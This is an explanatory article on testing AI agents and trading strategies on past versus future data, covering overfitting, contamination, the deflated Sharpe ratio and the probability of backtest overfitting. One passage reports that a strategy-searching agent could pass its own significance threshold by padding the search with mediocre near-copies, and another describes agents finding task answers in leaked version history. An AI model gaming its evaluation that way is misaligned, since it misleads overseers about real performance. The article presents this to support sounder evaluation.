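# Testing AI Agents on Past Data and on Future Events: Overfitting, Contamination and Live Evaluation

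## Two ways to test an agent: on the past and on the future

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text, works through a task in steps using tools. The model makes a plan, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the plan into actions (a web search, an edit to a file, an order to buy shares) and returns the results. The model then plans again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from other programs that contain a language model. Many agents also have a scaffold, which is extra software that supplies things like tools or a memory.

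All of these parts affect how well the agent does. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a restrictive harness can hold a capable model back, so any test of an agent also measures its harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines an agent's configuration as the model's parameters together with its scaffold. An agent with a different prompt or search tool is therefore a different agent for measurement purposes.

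People usually compare configurations with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The headline score is normally an average, so an agent that solves 73 of 100 tasks scores 73%. *New Report*, written by statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and published in February 2026, distinguishes two readings of that number: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these particular 100 tasks, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of tasks like them. Most people who quote a score care about generalized accuracy, but they know it less precisely. The standard error on 73 out of 100 is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 100), or about 4.4 percentage points. Even if the 100 tasks are a fair random draw, the agent's generalized accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 64% to 82%.

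Investors have long had a similar problem. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have done on historical data. For example, a computer can apply the rule "hold a share while its price is above its average for the past 200 days" to twenty years of prices in seconds and add up the profit. *The Dangers of Backtesting*, part of an online finance textbook, says this profit proves nothing, because nobody can rerun history with different luck. It says a backtest is good for rejecting bad strategies, but people get into trouble when they use one to improve a strategy. Researchers who test language models on past events have since adopted the term "backtest".

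### One agent, tested twice

Suppose a team finishes an agent in December 2026 and wants to know how well it predicts events. The team first gives it 100 yes-or-no questions about events of 2025. Each question has an as-of date, and the agent must answer as though it knew nothing from after that date. The answers already exist, so the team can score the agent the same day. This is a retrospective benchmark, a fixed set of tasks whose answers existed before anyone tested the agent.

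Then the team gives the same agent 100 questions about January 2027. The team records the agent's final answers, which nobody can mark until the events have happened. This is called a prospective, or live, evaluation. ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark of AI forecasts, works this way.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls live testing the gold standard but explains that researchers often do without it because questions can take months or years to resolve. A team that wants to compare this week's prompt with last week's, or a new model with the old one, needs a result now, and only a test on past data can provide it.

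Say the agent gets 85 of the 2025 questions right and 70 of the January 2027 ones. The model may have read about the events of 2025 during its training, or the team may have spent the autumn adjusting the prompt until the 2025 score looked good. The January questions may also just have been harder. Or the training text may cover the background to the 2025 events in detail and the run-up to January 2027 hardly at all, so the agent legitimately knows more about the earlier period. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this last effect recency. They proved that no number of forecasts and outcomes is enough on its own to distinguish recency from memorised answers. The gap between the two scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but a poor measure of how much the model or the team cheated.

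### Selection bias and contamination

Two of those explanations are errors in the test itself, and they work quite differently.

Selection bias is the inflation of a score that comes from reporting the best of several noisy trials. A trial here is any strategy, model, prompt or agent configuration that somebody scored, whether or not they published the score. For example, a lottery winner may sincerely explain how to pick numbers, but the explanation leaves out the millions of tickets that lost. *The Dangers of Backtesting* describes many published investment discoveries as winning tickets from a draw with an undisclosed number of entries.

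The same thing happens with agents, sometimes openly. FinMem is a trading agent that combines a language model with a layered memory and has an adjustable risk setting. Its developers chose the setting that earned the highest cumulative return during the test period, according to *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 such studies by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026). The developers also ran five repeated trials and a significance test, which help account for randomness between runs but don't correct for having picked the setting on the test data.

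Agents can make overfitting worse by searching for strategies themselves. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, notes that an agent which proposes, tests and refines strategies in a loop may run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any result. The operator can honestly believe that the result came from one attempt.

The other error is contamination, in which test answers, or information that gives them away, reach the model through its training data or its tools. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates this with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one after working through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. The marks alone don't show which student saw the key.

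An agent can get a test's answers from its model's training data or find them while the test is running. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the first case, a model trained on the benchmark itself, under "data contamination". Angulo and colleagues give an example of the second, a coding task whose project folder still contains, in its version history, the fix that the agent has to write. When the test has a time order, as with share prices or forecasting questions, contamination is called look-ahead, which means that the agent uses information from after the moment of decision.

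Selection bias can arise without any leak, but only over many trials, while contamination can ruin a single trial. Correcting for one therefore doesn't correct for the other. Finance has statistics that correct for the number of trials, chiefly the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting. Gencay tried both on a strategy deliberately given access to future information, and it passed. The tests are designed to detect results due to luck, and this strategy's results came from the leaked information.

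Live evaluation rules out leaked outcomes, because an outcome that does not exist yet cannot be in anybody's training data. Selection bias is still possible, since a team can enter twenty agents in a live contest, wait for the results and publicise only the winner.

### Cutoffs, samples and scores

Whether a past event is safe to use depends first on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Subtracting the cutoff from the date a question resolved gives the number of days between them. With a cutoff of 1 March 2026, the model should not have seen the answer to a question that resolved on 15 April 2026 (+45 days), but it may have seen the answer to one that resolved on 15 January (−45 days). A positive number is not a guarantee. Paleka and colleagues observe that developers state cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and that some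 stated dates may cover only the main phase of training, with more material added afterwards. They treat the release date as the firm limit, at least for the model's own weights, since those normally stay fixed from then on.

In-sample data is the data used to choose a strategy or model, and out-of-sample data is the data kept apart to judge that choice. If a trader tests many rules on seven years of prices, the best one might earn 12% a year over that period but only 3% a year over the next three years. Some of that drop of 9 percentage points may come from a change in the market, but much of it is usually luck that did not repeat. The trader can easily lose the separation between the two kinds of data by adjusting the rule after seeing the three-year result and then testing it on the same three years again. This uses the out-of-sample data to help choose the rule, and after enough rounds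 those three years have become in-sample data too.

The standard score for trading results is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that returns 10% in an average year, when cash pays 4% and the excess return has a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a trader from looking skilled merely by betting more, because doubling the stake with borrowed money roughly doubles both the average excess return and its standard deviation. The strategy that Gencay rigged with future information had a Sharpe ratio of 35, far higher than any strategy of this kind achieves without that information.

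The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows nothing about the questions can score exactly 0.25 by answering 50% to all of them.

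Leaked answers can make a language model look like a much better forecaster than it is. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a model 93 questions that opened in 2025, along with web pages from a date-filtered Google search. They chose questions for which at least one of those pages gave away the answer. With only the clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.242 (lower is better), barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked strong hints or the answer itself, it scored 0.108.

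### What carries over from finance

Much of the vocabulary of trading has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Quantitative finance | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Strategy (a trading rule and its settings) | Model configuration (model, prompt, tools, harness) |
| Trading day | Task |
| Backtest | Retrospective benchmark |
| Live trading | Live evaluation |
| Backtests that nobody reported | Model variants that nobody reported |

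The last row is the main reason for the comparison. In both fields, the reader sees one good result and has to guess how many others there were, and finance researchers have spent longer working out how to deal with this. The comparison is still inexact in at least three ways.

Tasks have no natural time order, except for forecasting questions, which come with dates. Shuffling the problems in a mathematics benchmark doesn't change the average score, but shuffling trading days makes the 200-day rule meaningless, because the rule depends on their order. A trader can therefore choose a rule using earlier data and judge it on later data. Mathematics problems have no such order, so someone has to decide how to divide them, and two problems from the same template may end up on opposite sides of the split.

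Markets also react to the people trading in them, unlike mathematics problems, which get no harder when an agent solves them. A large buy order pushes up the price the buyer pays. A backtest replays past prices without the effect of the strategy's own orders, so it tends to overstate the strategy's performance unless somebody adds the missing costs. Gencay, for instance, deducts commissions and each simulated trade's estimated effect on the price. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of a system called TradingAgents, on five stocks over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after them, though the ratio cannot be recomputed from the published figures. Live trading with real money removes the need to estimate these costs, which is why the company Nof1 chose it for Alpha Arena, its trading contest between language models, according to its *Exploring the Limits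 of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

The most awkward difference is memory. A language model trained on the news of March 2020 may well have retained what the market did that month, while a rule with one or two settings has nowhere to store it. The traditional precaution in finance is to feed a strategy only the data available on each simulated date. That is enough for a simple rule, but it doesn't account for what a language model absorbed in training. Xu and colleagues found that, of the 16 trading-agent studies to which the question applied, 11 disclosed nothing about the model's possible memory of the test period and none documented it fully.

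Memory can also bias tests in finance. Human researchers lived through the years they test on and remember when markets crashed, and *The Dangers of Backtesting* cites the conclusion that live trading is the only true out-of-sample test. But a person's memory mostly affects which rules they think to try, whereas a language model can recall the outcome when it is supposed to be predicting it.

A buyer choosing between two agents can get scores on last year's questions this afternoon, or wait several weeks for scores on next month's. When is a good score on past questions evidence that an agent can do new tasks, and what does the buyer gain by waiting?

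## How choosing the best of many trials inflates a score

The more configurations somebody tries before reporting a good score on past questions, the weaker that score is as evidence. Finance researchers can calculate how much weaker if they know the number of trials. They work out how well the best of that many strategies would score if none had any skill, then check whether the reported strategy did clearly better.

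### The best of N skill-less trials

Suppose a researcher backtests N strategies, none of which has any skill. Their scores vary around zero by luck alone. Measured in standard deviations, each score behaves like a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw averages 0, but the higher of two draws averages 0.56, and the average for the best of N draws keeps rising as N grows.

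To find the average for larger N, let Φ(x) be the probability that a draw falls below x. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a value of x. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of draws fall below 2.33. Let a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), the value that on average one draw in N exceeds. With 100 trials, a is 2.33, and on average one of the 100 scores exceeds it.

The best score tends to be a little higher than a, and how much higher depends on how quickly the bell curve thins out. Near a, the curve's upper tail is close to exponential, which means that climbing by some fixed distance b divides the chance of a draw getting that high by e (about 2.718). This makes b equal to Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) − a, or 2.68 − 2.33 = 0.35 for 100 trials. The chance that one draw exceeds a + xb is then about exp(−x)/N. The chance that all N draws stay below that height is (1 − exp(−x)/N) to the power N,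 which is close to exp(−exp(−x)) when N is large. This is the Gumbel distribution, which engineers use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. Its mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant γ, about 0.5772. The expected best score is therefore a + γb, which written out in full is

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

For 100 trials this gives 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 = 2.53 standard deviations. For 10 trials it gives 1.57, and for 1,000 trials 3.26.

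Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, applied this formula to backtests. With y years of data, luck gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 1 for a single year. A researcher who tries ten useless strategies on one year of data will on average find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.57, which looks excellent. A rule with seven on-off settings has 2⁷ = 128 versions, and trying them all raises the expected best ratio above 2.6. Most of the inflation comes from the first few trials, since going from 10 trials to 1,000 only about doubles the expected best score.

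A simulation in *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post with code, closely matches the formula. It drew 100 random Sharpe ratios for strategies with no skill, kept the best, and repeated this 10,000 times. The best Sharpe ratio averaged 2.50, against 2.53 from the formula. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) simulated ten years of daily returns that no strategy could predict, and picked the strategy with the most extreme result in either direction. The winner looked statistically significant at the 5% level 40% of the time when picked from 10 strategies, and 92% of the time when picked from 50. Out of sample, the winners did no better than a single strategy with no skill, regardless of how many strategies they were picked from.

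### From a raw Sharpe ratio to a deflated one

A backtest gives only an estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio, and the estimate is less reliable when the record is short or the returns are lopsided. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* (2012), dealt with both problems in the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR):

PSR(SR\*) = Φ( (SR − SR\*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²) )

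Here SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, usually per day, and SR\* is the benchmark it has to beat. T is the number of returns, s is their skewness and k is their kurtosis. The numerator grows with the square root of T, so four times as much data doubles it for the same lead over the benchmark.

The denominator corrects for the shape of the returns. Skewness measures how lopsided they are. It is negative for a strategy that makes small steady gains and occasionally loses a lot, like selling insurance. A short record of such a strategy can easily contain too few of the big losses, so negative skewness makes the denominator larger, which lowers the PSR when the strategy is ahead of its benchmark. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extremes are more common.

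*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) points out that the correction leaves out serial correlation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. It also doesn't account for the market's calm and turbulent spells. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a different margin of error for the Sharpe ratio that does.

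The PSR treats a backtest as the only one anybody ran. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrected for the search as well. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is the PSR with the benchmark set to the score that the best of N skill-less trials would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × E[max]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, so √V is their standard deviation. The formula for E[max] gives a result in standard deviations, and multiplying by √V converts it into a Sharpe ratio. The threshold therefore rises with both the number of trials and the spread of their results.

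In the blog post's example, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days (about five years). It was the best of 100 trials, whose annual Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

1. The annual threshold is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79.
2. Dividing by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year, gives daily figures of 0.1575 for the strategy and 0.1127 for the threshold.
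3. The top of the fraction is (0.1575 − 0.1127) × √1,249 = 1.58.
4. The bottom is √(1 + 3 × 0.1575 + 9/4 × 0.1575²) = 1.24.
5. The DSR is Φ(1.58 / 1.24) = Φ(1.28) = 0.90.

This falls short of 0.95, the usual pass mark. Had the returns been normally distributed, the DSR would have been 0.94, so the lopsided returns matter a little. The number of trials matters far more, as the same backtest shows when only N changes:

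| Number of trials | Annual threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 |

An actual search by a language-model agent gave a similar result. The best strategy that Gencay's agent found had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. The system recorded all 102 trials, and accounting for them gave a threshold of 1.21 and a DSR of 0.86.

A DSR of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was exactly at the threshold would have shown a worse result 90% of the time. People usually describe the DSR more loosely, as the probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the threshold. The blog post goes further and wrongly reads its 0.90 as a 10% chance that the strategy earns nothing. The chance that a strategy works also depends on how many strategies of its kind work. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton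 and Zoonekynd, lists this sort of confusion among five common mistakes.

### How long a backtest needs to be

The same formula shows how much data a search needs. With y years of data, the best of N skill-less strategies has an average annual Sharpe ratio of E[max]/√y. Setting this equal to some target S and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

y = (E[max] / S)²

Bailey and colleagues give the example of 45 independent trials and a target Sharpe ratio of 1. For N = 45, E[max] is 2.24, and 2.24² is 5.0, so the best of 45 useless strategies tested on five years of data will have a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. On two years of data, about seven trials are enough to reach the same ratio. Halving the target quadruples the length of data, so the best of 45 useless strategies will have an average Sharpe ratio of 0.5 on 20 years of data.

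A simpler formula, 2 ln(N)/S², doesn't require normal distribution tables, but it gives an upper bound that can be well above the real figure. For 45 trials, the bound is 7.6 years.

When 45 skill-less strategies are tested on five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio among them is 1 on average. The best result can fall above or below that average, and the chance that at least one strategy reaches 1 is about 44%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 configurations on that much data is "almost guaranteed" to find a skill-less strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. Even so, a 44% chance is much too high for anyone who wants to treat a Sharpe ratio of 1 as evidence of skill. Bailey and colleagues call their minimum backtest length necessary but not sufficient.

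### Why one hypothesis stated in advance faces almost no deflation

Pre-registration means writing down a hypothesis and how to test it before seeing any results. If a researcher pre-registers one strategy and tests only that, N is 1. The approximation for E[max] fails when N is 1, because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, but it isn't needed. A single trial of a strategy with no skill scores zero on average, so the threshold is zero and the DSR equals the PSR.

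With five years of data, a single pre-registered strategy needs an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.74 to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.95. If the strategy is instead the best of 100 trials that differ only by luck, it needs about 1.87.

Gencay's results include a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15. It scores 0.99 as a benchmark chosen in advance, but only 0.45 when deflated as though it had been the best of the agent's 102 trials. The returns are the same in both cases, but the best of 102 useless strategies would, on average, have a Sharpe ratio at least that high.

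Pre-registration helps much less when the hypothesis came from someone else's search of the same data. By 2014, researchers had published 316 "factors", characteristics that supposedly predict stock returns. According to the course notes *Backtesting and Validation*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that because of all this testing, a new factor should have a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 3, instead of the usual 2. Someone who picks one of these factors, pre-registers it and tests it on the years in which others discovered it has run only one trial, but the threshold should account for the hundreds of earlier trials.

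### Counting the trials

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is reliable only if the number of trials used to calculate it is accurate, and authors rarely report that number. Bailey and colleagues, who wrote in 2014 that authors "almost never" do, compare the omission to an old fraud. A manager emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half of them that prices will rise next month and the other half that they will fall. The manager then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process each month with the rest. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row, and they have not been told about the other 10,230 recipients.

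Most researchers who leave out N aren't trying to deceive anyone. They may not have kept count, or may not have thought of an abandoned idea as a trial. *The Dangers of Backtesting* recommends recording every backtest on a dataset for this reason, though even a complete record leaves some awkward choices.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had a ledger of 545 trials when it evaluated its pre-registered trading strategies. Most of the trials had produced other measures, such as prediction losses, so the paper couldn't calculate the variance of the Sharpe ratios across them and used the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio estimate instead. With only 139 test days, the threshold Sharpe ratio came to 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year. None of the strategies came close. After a search of that size, 139 days are too few to tell whether the strategies worked, so the result doesn't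 show that they were worthless.

The choice of variance can decide whether a strategy passes. In the blog post's example, the trials had a variance of 0.5, but luck alone would produce a variance of about 0.2 over five years. The rest would have to come from real differences between the strategies, perhaps because some were terrible. Using a variance of 0.2 raises the DSR from 0.90 to 0.99. So testing a few terrible strategies lowers the winner's DSR, even though the winner hasn't changed.

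Near-copies have the opposite effect. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gencay showed that adding a trial with an average score usually lowers the threshold, because it shrinks the measured spread faster than it raises E[max]. When Gencay inserted 30 mediocre near-copies into records of 12 real searches, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. An agent with access to its own threshold could therefore make its best strategy pass by adding mediocre near-copies to the search. Gencay proposes either setting a minimum for the variance before the search starts or never letting the threshold fall.

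### How many of the trials are independent?

The formula for E[max] assumes independent trials, but most searches produce many versions of the same idea. A rule that holds a share while its price is above its 200-day average makes nearly the same trades as one that uses a 201-day average. Counting them as two trials overstates the number of independent chances to get a high score by luck.

Bailey and colleagues give a good example of this, although they use it to make a different point. They generated about four years of purely random daily prices and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on a certain day of each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. If all 8,800 had been independent, the expected best would have been about 1.9. An expected best of 1.27 corresponds to about 100 independent trials. That figure is very rough because it comes from a single random run, but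 it is clearly far below 8,800.

Researchers estimate the effective number of trials in several ways:

- **Average correlation.** If the average correlation between pairs of trials is r, the effective number is N / (1 + (N − 1)r). With 100 trials and an average correlation of 0.1, this is about 9.
- **Eigenvalues.** Nikolopoulos divides N² by the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the trials' correlation matrix. The result is N when the trials are unrelated and 1 when they are all identical.
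- **Clustering.** An algorithm groups trials whose returns move together, and each group counts as one trial. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes one designed for this purpose, which also supplies the variance.

These methods can give very different results. For searches of about 100 trials, Gencay got an effective number of trials of 10 to 32 from the average correlation and 6 to 8 from an eigenvalue method. Using an effective number instead of the full count would have lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36 in annual Sharpe ratio, enough for a borderline strategy to pass.

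An effective number can also be too low. Nikolopoulos simulated 500 strategies with no skill, which fell into 10 groups of identical copies. The estimated effective number was 10.1, and the formula based on it predicted a best score of 1.95, close to the actual average of 1.90. But when the strategies within each group had a correlation of 0.6, the average best score was 3.07 and the prediction was only 2.33. With all 500 in one group, the effective number was 2.8 and the prediction was 1.34, roughly half of the actual 2.56. Nikolopoulos describes the method as robust except in that last, extreme case, but the error was also substantial with ten correlated groups, where the actual score exceeded the prediction by more than 30%.

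This happens because much of each strategy's score is still independent luck when the correlation is 0.6. The independent part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6) = 0.63, and the best of 500 such parts averages about 1.9 before adding the part the strategies share. A correlation of 0.6 is easily high enough for an eigenvalue method to count 500 strategies as three, even though each of the 500 adds its own chance of a lucky score.

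The safest approach is to calculate the DSR with both the full and the effective number of trials. Both often give the same verdict. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to 9 clusters and got a DSR of 0.40, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 against a threshold of 0.11. Using all 2,304 trials with the same variance would give a DSR of about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether 9 was the right number. If a strategy passes only with the effective number, the case for it depends on whether the clustering is right.

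### Other corrections for multiple trials

The DSR is one of several corrections, which don't all test the same thing. In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2013) proposed a "haircut", a reduction in the reported Sharpe ratio. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) explains that the method converts the Sharpe ratio into a t-statistic and then into a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme without any skill. It then raises the p-value to allow for the number of tests and converts it back into a lower Sharpe ratio.

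The simplest adjustment, called Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With 100 tests and ten years of data, it cuts a Sharpe ratio of 1 by 55%, to about 0.45, but a Sharpe ratio of 2 by only 12%, to about 1.76. Applying the same percentage discount to every backtest would therefore reduce the strongest results too much and weak ones too little.

The DSR is stricter than a Bonferroni test. If 100 independent trials differ only by luck, the best one must be 4.2 standard deviations above zero to reach a DSR of 0.95, which happens about 0.15% of the time when none of the strategies has skill. A one-sided Bonferroni test that allows a false positive in 5% of searches requires only 3.3 standard deviations. Requiring a DSR of 0.95 therefore does not set the false-positive rate at 5%, and it will reject some good strategies that Bonferroni would accept.

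White's Reality Check, from 2000, tests whether the best strategy in a set really beats a benchmark. It removes each strategy's average advantage over the benchmark, then repeatedly resamples the historical returns of all the strategies together and records how well the best one does each time. If the actual best strategy did better than nearly all of these simulated winners, luck is an unlikely explanation. Resampling the strategies together preserves the correlations between them, so there is no need to estimate an effective number of trials.

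The Reality Check loses power when the set includes many bad strategies, because it treats them as if they matched the benchmark. Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by giving clearly inferior strategies less influence. Romano and Wolf's stepwise method, from the same year, goes further and identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark, as *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains. These tests need the return history of every strategy the researcher tried, whereas the DSR needs only a count and a variance. Nikolopoulos adds that in machine learning the number of strategies is often unclear, because the search adapts to its own results.

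The model confidence set procedure starts with all the strategies and removes the worst, one at a time, until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable. The remaining set should include the best strategy with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *How hard is it to pick the right model?* (Aparicio and López de Prado, 2018) tested the procedure on simulated trading strategies and found that it was not robust to multiple testing. It could identify the better strategies only when their Sharpe ratios were higher than almost any seen in practice. For comparison, the paper gives the S&P 500 a Sharpe ratio of 0.38 for 1996 to 2014.

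An investor may care less about whether the top strategy did better than chance than about how well it is likely to perform in the future. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) estimates the true Sharpe ratio of the strategy with the highest observed ratio. That strategy may not have the highest true ratio, and the estimate depends on how the strategies' returns are correlated.

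## The probability of backtest overfitting, step by step

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) depends on the number of independent trials, which is often a rough guess. A researcher who has kept the full results of every trial can avoid guessing by repeating the selection on half of the data and testing the winner on the other half. If selecting the top scorer is useful, the winner should at least beat the typical strategy on that second half.

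Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define this probability (PBO) as the share of splits in which the in-sample winner ranks at or below the median out of sample. They make the splits using combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV).

An ordinary hold-out test uses only one split, so a good strategy can fail because the held-back months happened not to suit it. If the researcher holds back the most recent data, they also can't use the period most like the future to choose a strategy. CSCV uses every part of the data for both choosing and judging strategies. However, it needs at least two candidates, as *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) points out, so a single strategy fixed in advance has no PBO.

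### From a score matrix to PBO

1. Build the score matrix, with one row per period and one column per trial. For 100 strategies over 1,000 trading days, it holds 1,000 rows and 100 columns of daily profits and losses. Every column must cover the same days.
2. Cut the rows into an even number S of equal blocks, keeping the days in order.
3. Take half of the blocks as in-sample data and the rest as out-of-sample data. Do this in every possible way.
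4. In each split, score every strategy on the in-sample half and find the winner.
5. Rank all N strategies on the out-of-sample half, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. The winner's relative rank ω is its rank divided by N + 1.
6. Calculate λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is positive if the winner ranks above the median, zero at the median and negative below it.
7. PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

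The logarithm doesn't change PBO, because λ is zero or less exactly when ω is 0.5 or less. It spreads out the ranks near the top and bottom, which makes a chart of the results easier to read.

Four blocks give 6 splits and 16 blocks give 12,870 (the original paper misprints this as 12,780). Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 for most purposes. With four years of daily data, each block is a quarter of a year, long enough to keep most short-term patterns in the returns intact. Using 24 blocks would give 2.7 million splits, but the blocks would be shorter. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* warns that the choice of S, the number of blocks, can change the result considerably, and a reader who sees only the final PBO can't tell whether it did.

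### Four blocks and three models

The same steps work on a benchmark. Suppose a buyer has scores for three models on 400 coding tasks, in four blocks of 100:

| Model | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 80 | 58 | 64 | 71.5 |
| B | 62 | 60 | 82 | 78 | 70.5 |
| C | 71 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 70.5 |

Model A leads by one point. To make the first split, choose a model using blocks 1 and 2, where A averages 82, C 71 and B 61. A wins. On blocks 3 and 4, however, A averages only 61 and comes last, so its rank is 1. That makes ω = 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25 and λ = ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. The other five splits go much the same way:

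| In-sample blocks | Winner and its score | Winner out of sample | The others out of sample | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A, 82 | 61 | B 80, C 70 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 1, 3 | B, 72 | 69 | A 72, C 70.5 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 1, 4 | A, 74 | 69 | B 71, C 70.5 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 2, 3 | B, 71 | 70 | A 74, C 70.5 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 2, 4 | A, 72 | 71 | B 72, C 70.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | B, 80 | 61 | A 82, C 71 | 0.25 | −1.10 |

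In all six splits λ is zero or less, so PBO is 1. The winner ranks last in five splits and exactly at the median in one. A stricter rule that counted only ranks below the median would give 5/6, or 0.83. The two rules can differ only when the number of candidates is odd, because with an even number no candidate can rank exactly at the median.

With three models, a random pick would land at or below the median two times out of three, compared with half the time with 100 candidates. A PBO of 1 is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting here than it would be with 100 candidates. The PBO describes the rule "buy whatever scored highest", not model A in particular, since B won half of the splits.

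Adding a model D that scores 85 in every block lowers PBO to 0. D ranks first in every in-sample and out-of-sample half, so ω is always 4/5 and λ is always 1.39. The choice between A, B and C is as unreliable as before, but it no longer affects PBO because D is always selected. PBO would also be 0 if D had scored 85 by memorising the answers to 85% of the tasks in each block.

### Performance degradation and probability of loss

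The same splits provide other figures, such as performance degradation, which compares the winners' in-sample scores with their out-of-sample scores. In the four-block example without D, the winners average 75.2 in sample and 66.8 out of sample, so their in-sample scores overstate their out-of-sample performance by 8.4 points on average.

Bailey and colleagues also fit a line through the pairs of scores and find that it usually slopes downwards. They say this is because a strategy fitted closely to the past becomes unfit for the future. But much of the slope is arithmetic. Model A averages 71.5 over all four blocks, so when it scores 82 on one half it has to score 61 on the other. Even a model that won every split would show a downward slope if its score varied at all between blocks, so the average drop is easier to interpret than the slope.

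The probability of loss is the share of splits in which the in-sample winner loses money out of sample. In one of the paper's examples, every in-sample winner had a Sharpe ratio between 1 and 3, but about 78% of them lost money out of sample, and PBO was 74%. Benchmark scores can't be negative, so a buyer would need a minimum other than zero, such as the score of the model already in use. If that minimum were 65, the in-sample winner would score below it out of sample in two of the six splits above.

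The paper's remaining test compares the whole range of the winners' out-of-sample results with those of a random choice. If the winners do at least as well at every level, any investor who prefers more money to less should prefer picking the winner.

### The original simulations

Bailey and colleagues tried PBO on made-up returns. All the strategies had an annual Sharpe ratio of zero except one, which they set to 0, 1 or 2:

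| Sharpe ratio of the odd one out | 100 strategies, 1,000 days | 200 strategies, 1,000 days | 100 strategies, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.04 |

PBO rises when there are more useless strategies to choose from, and falls when the good strategy is better or the record is longer, as a measure of overfitting should.

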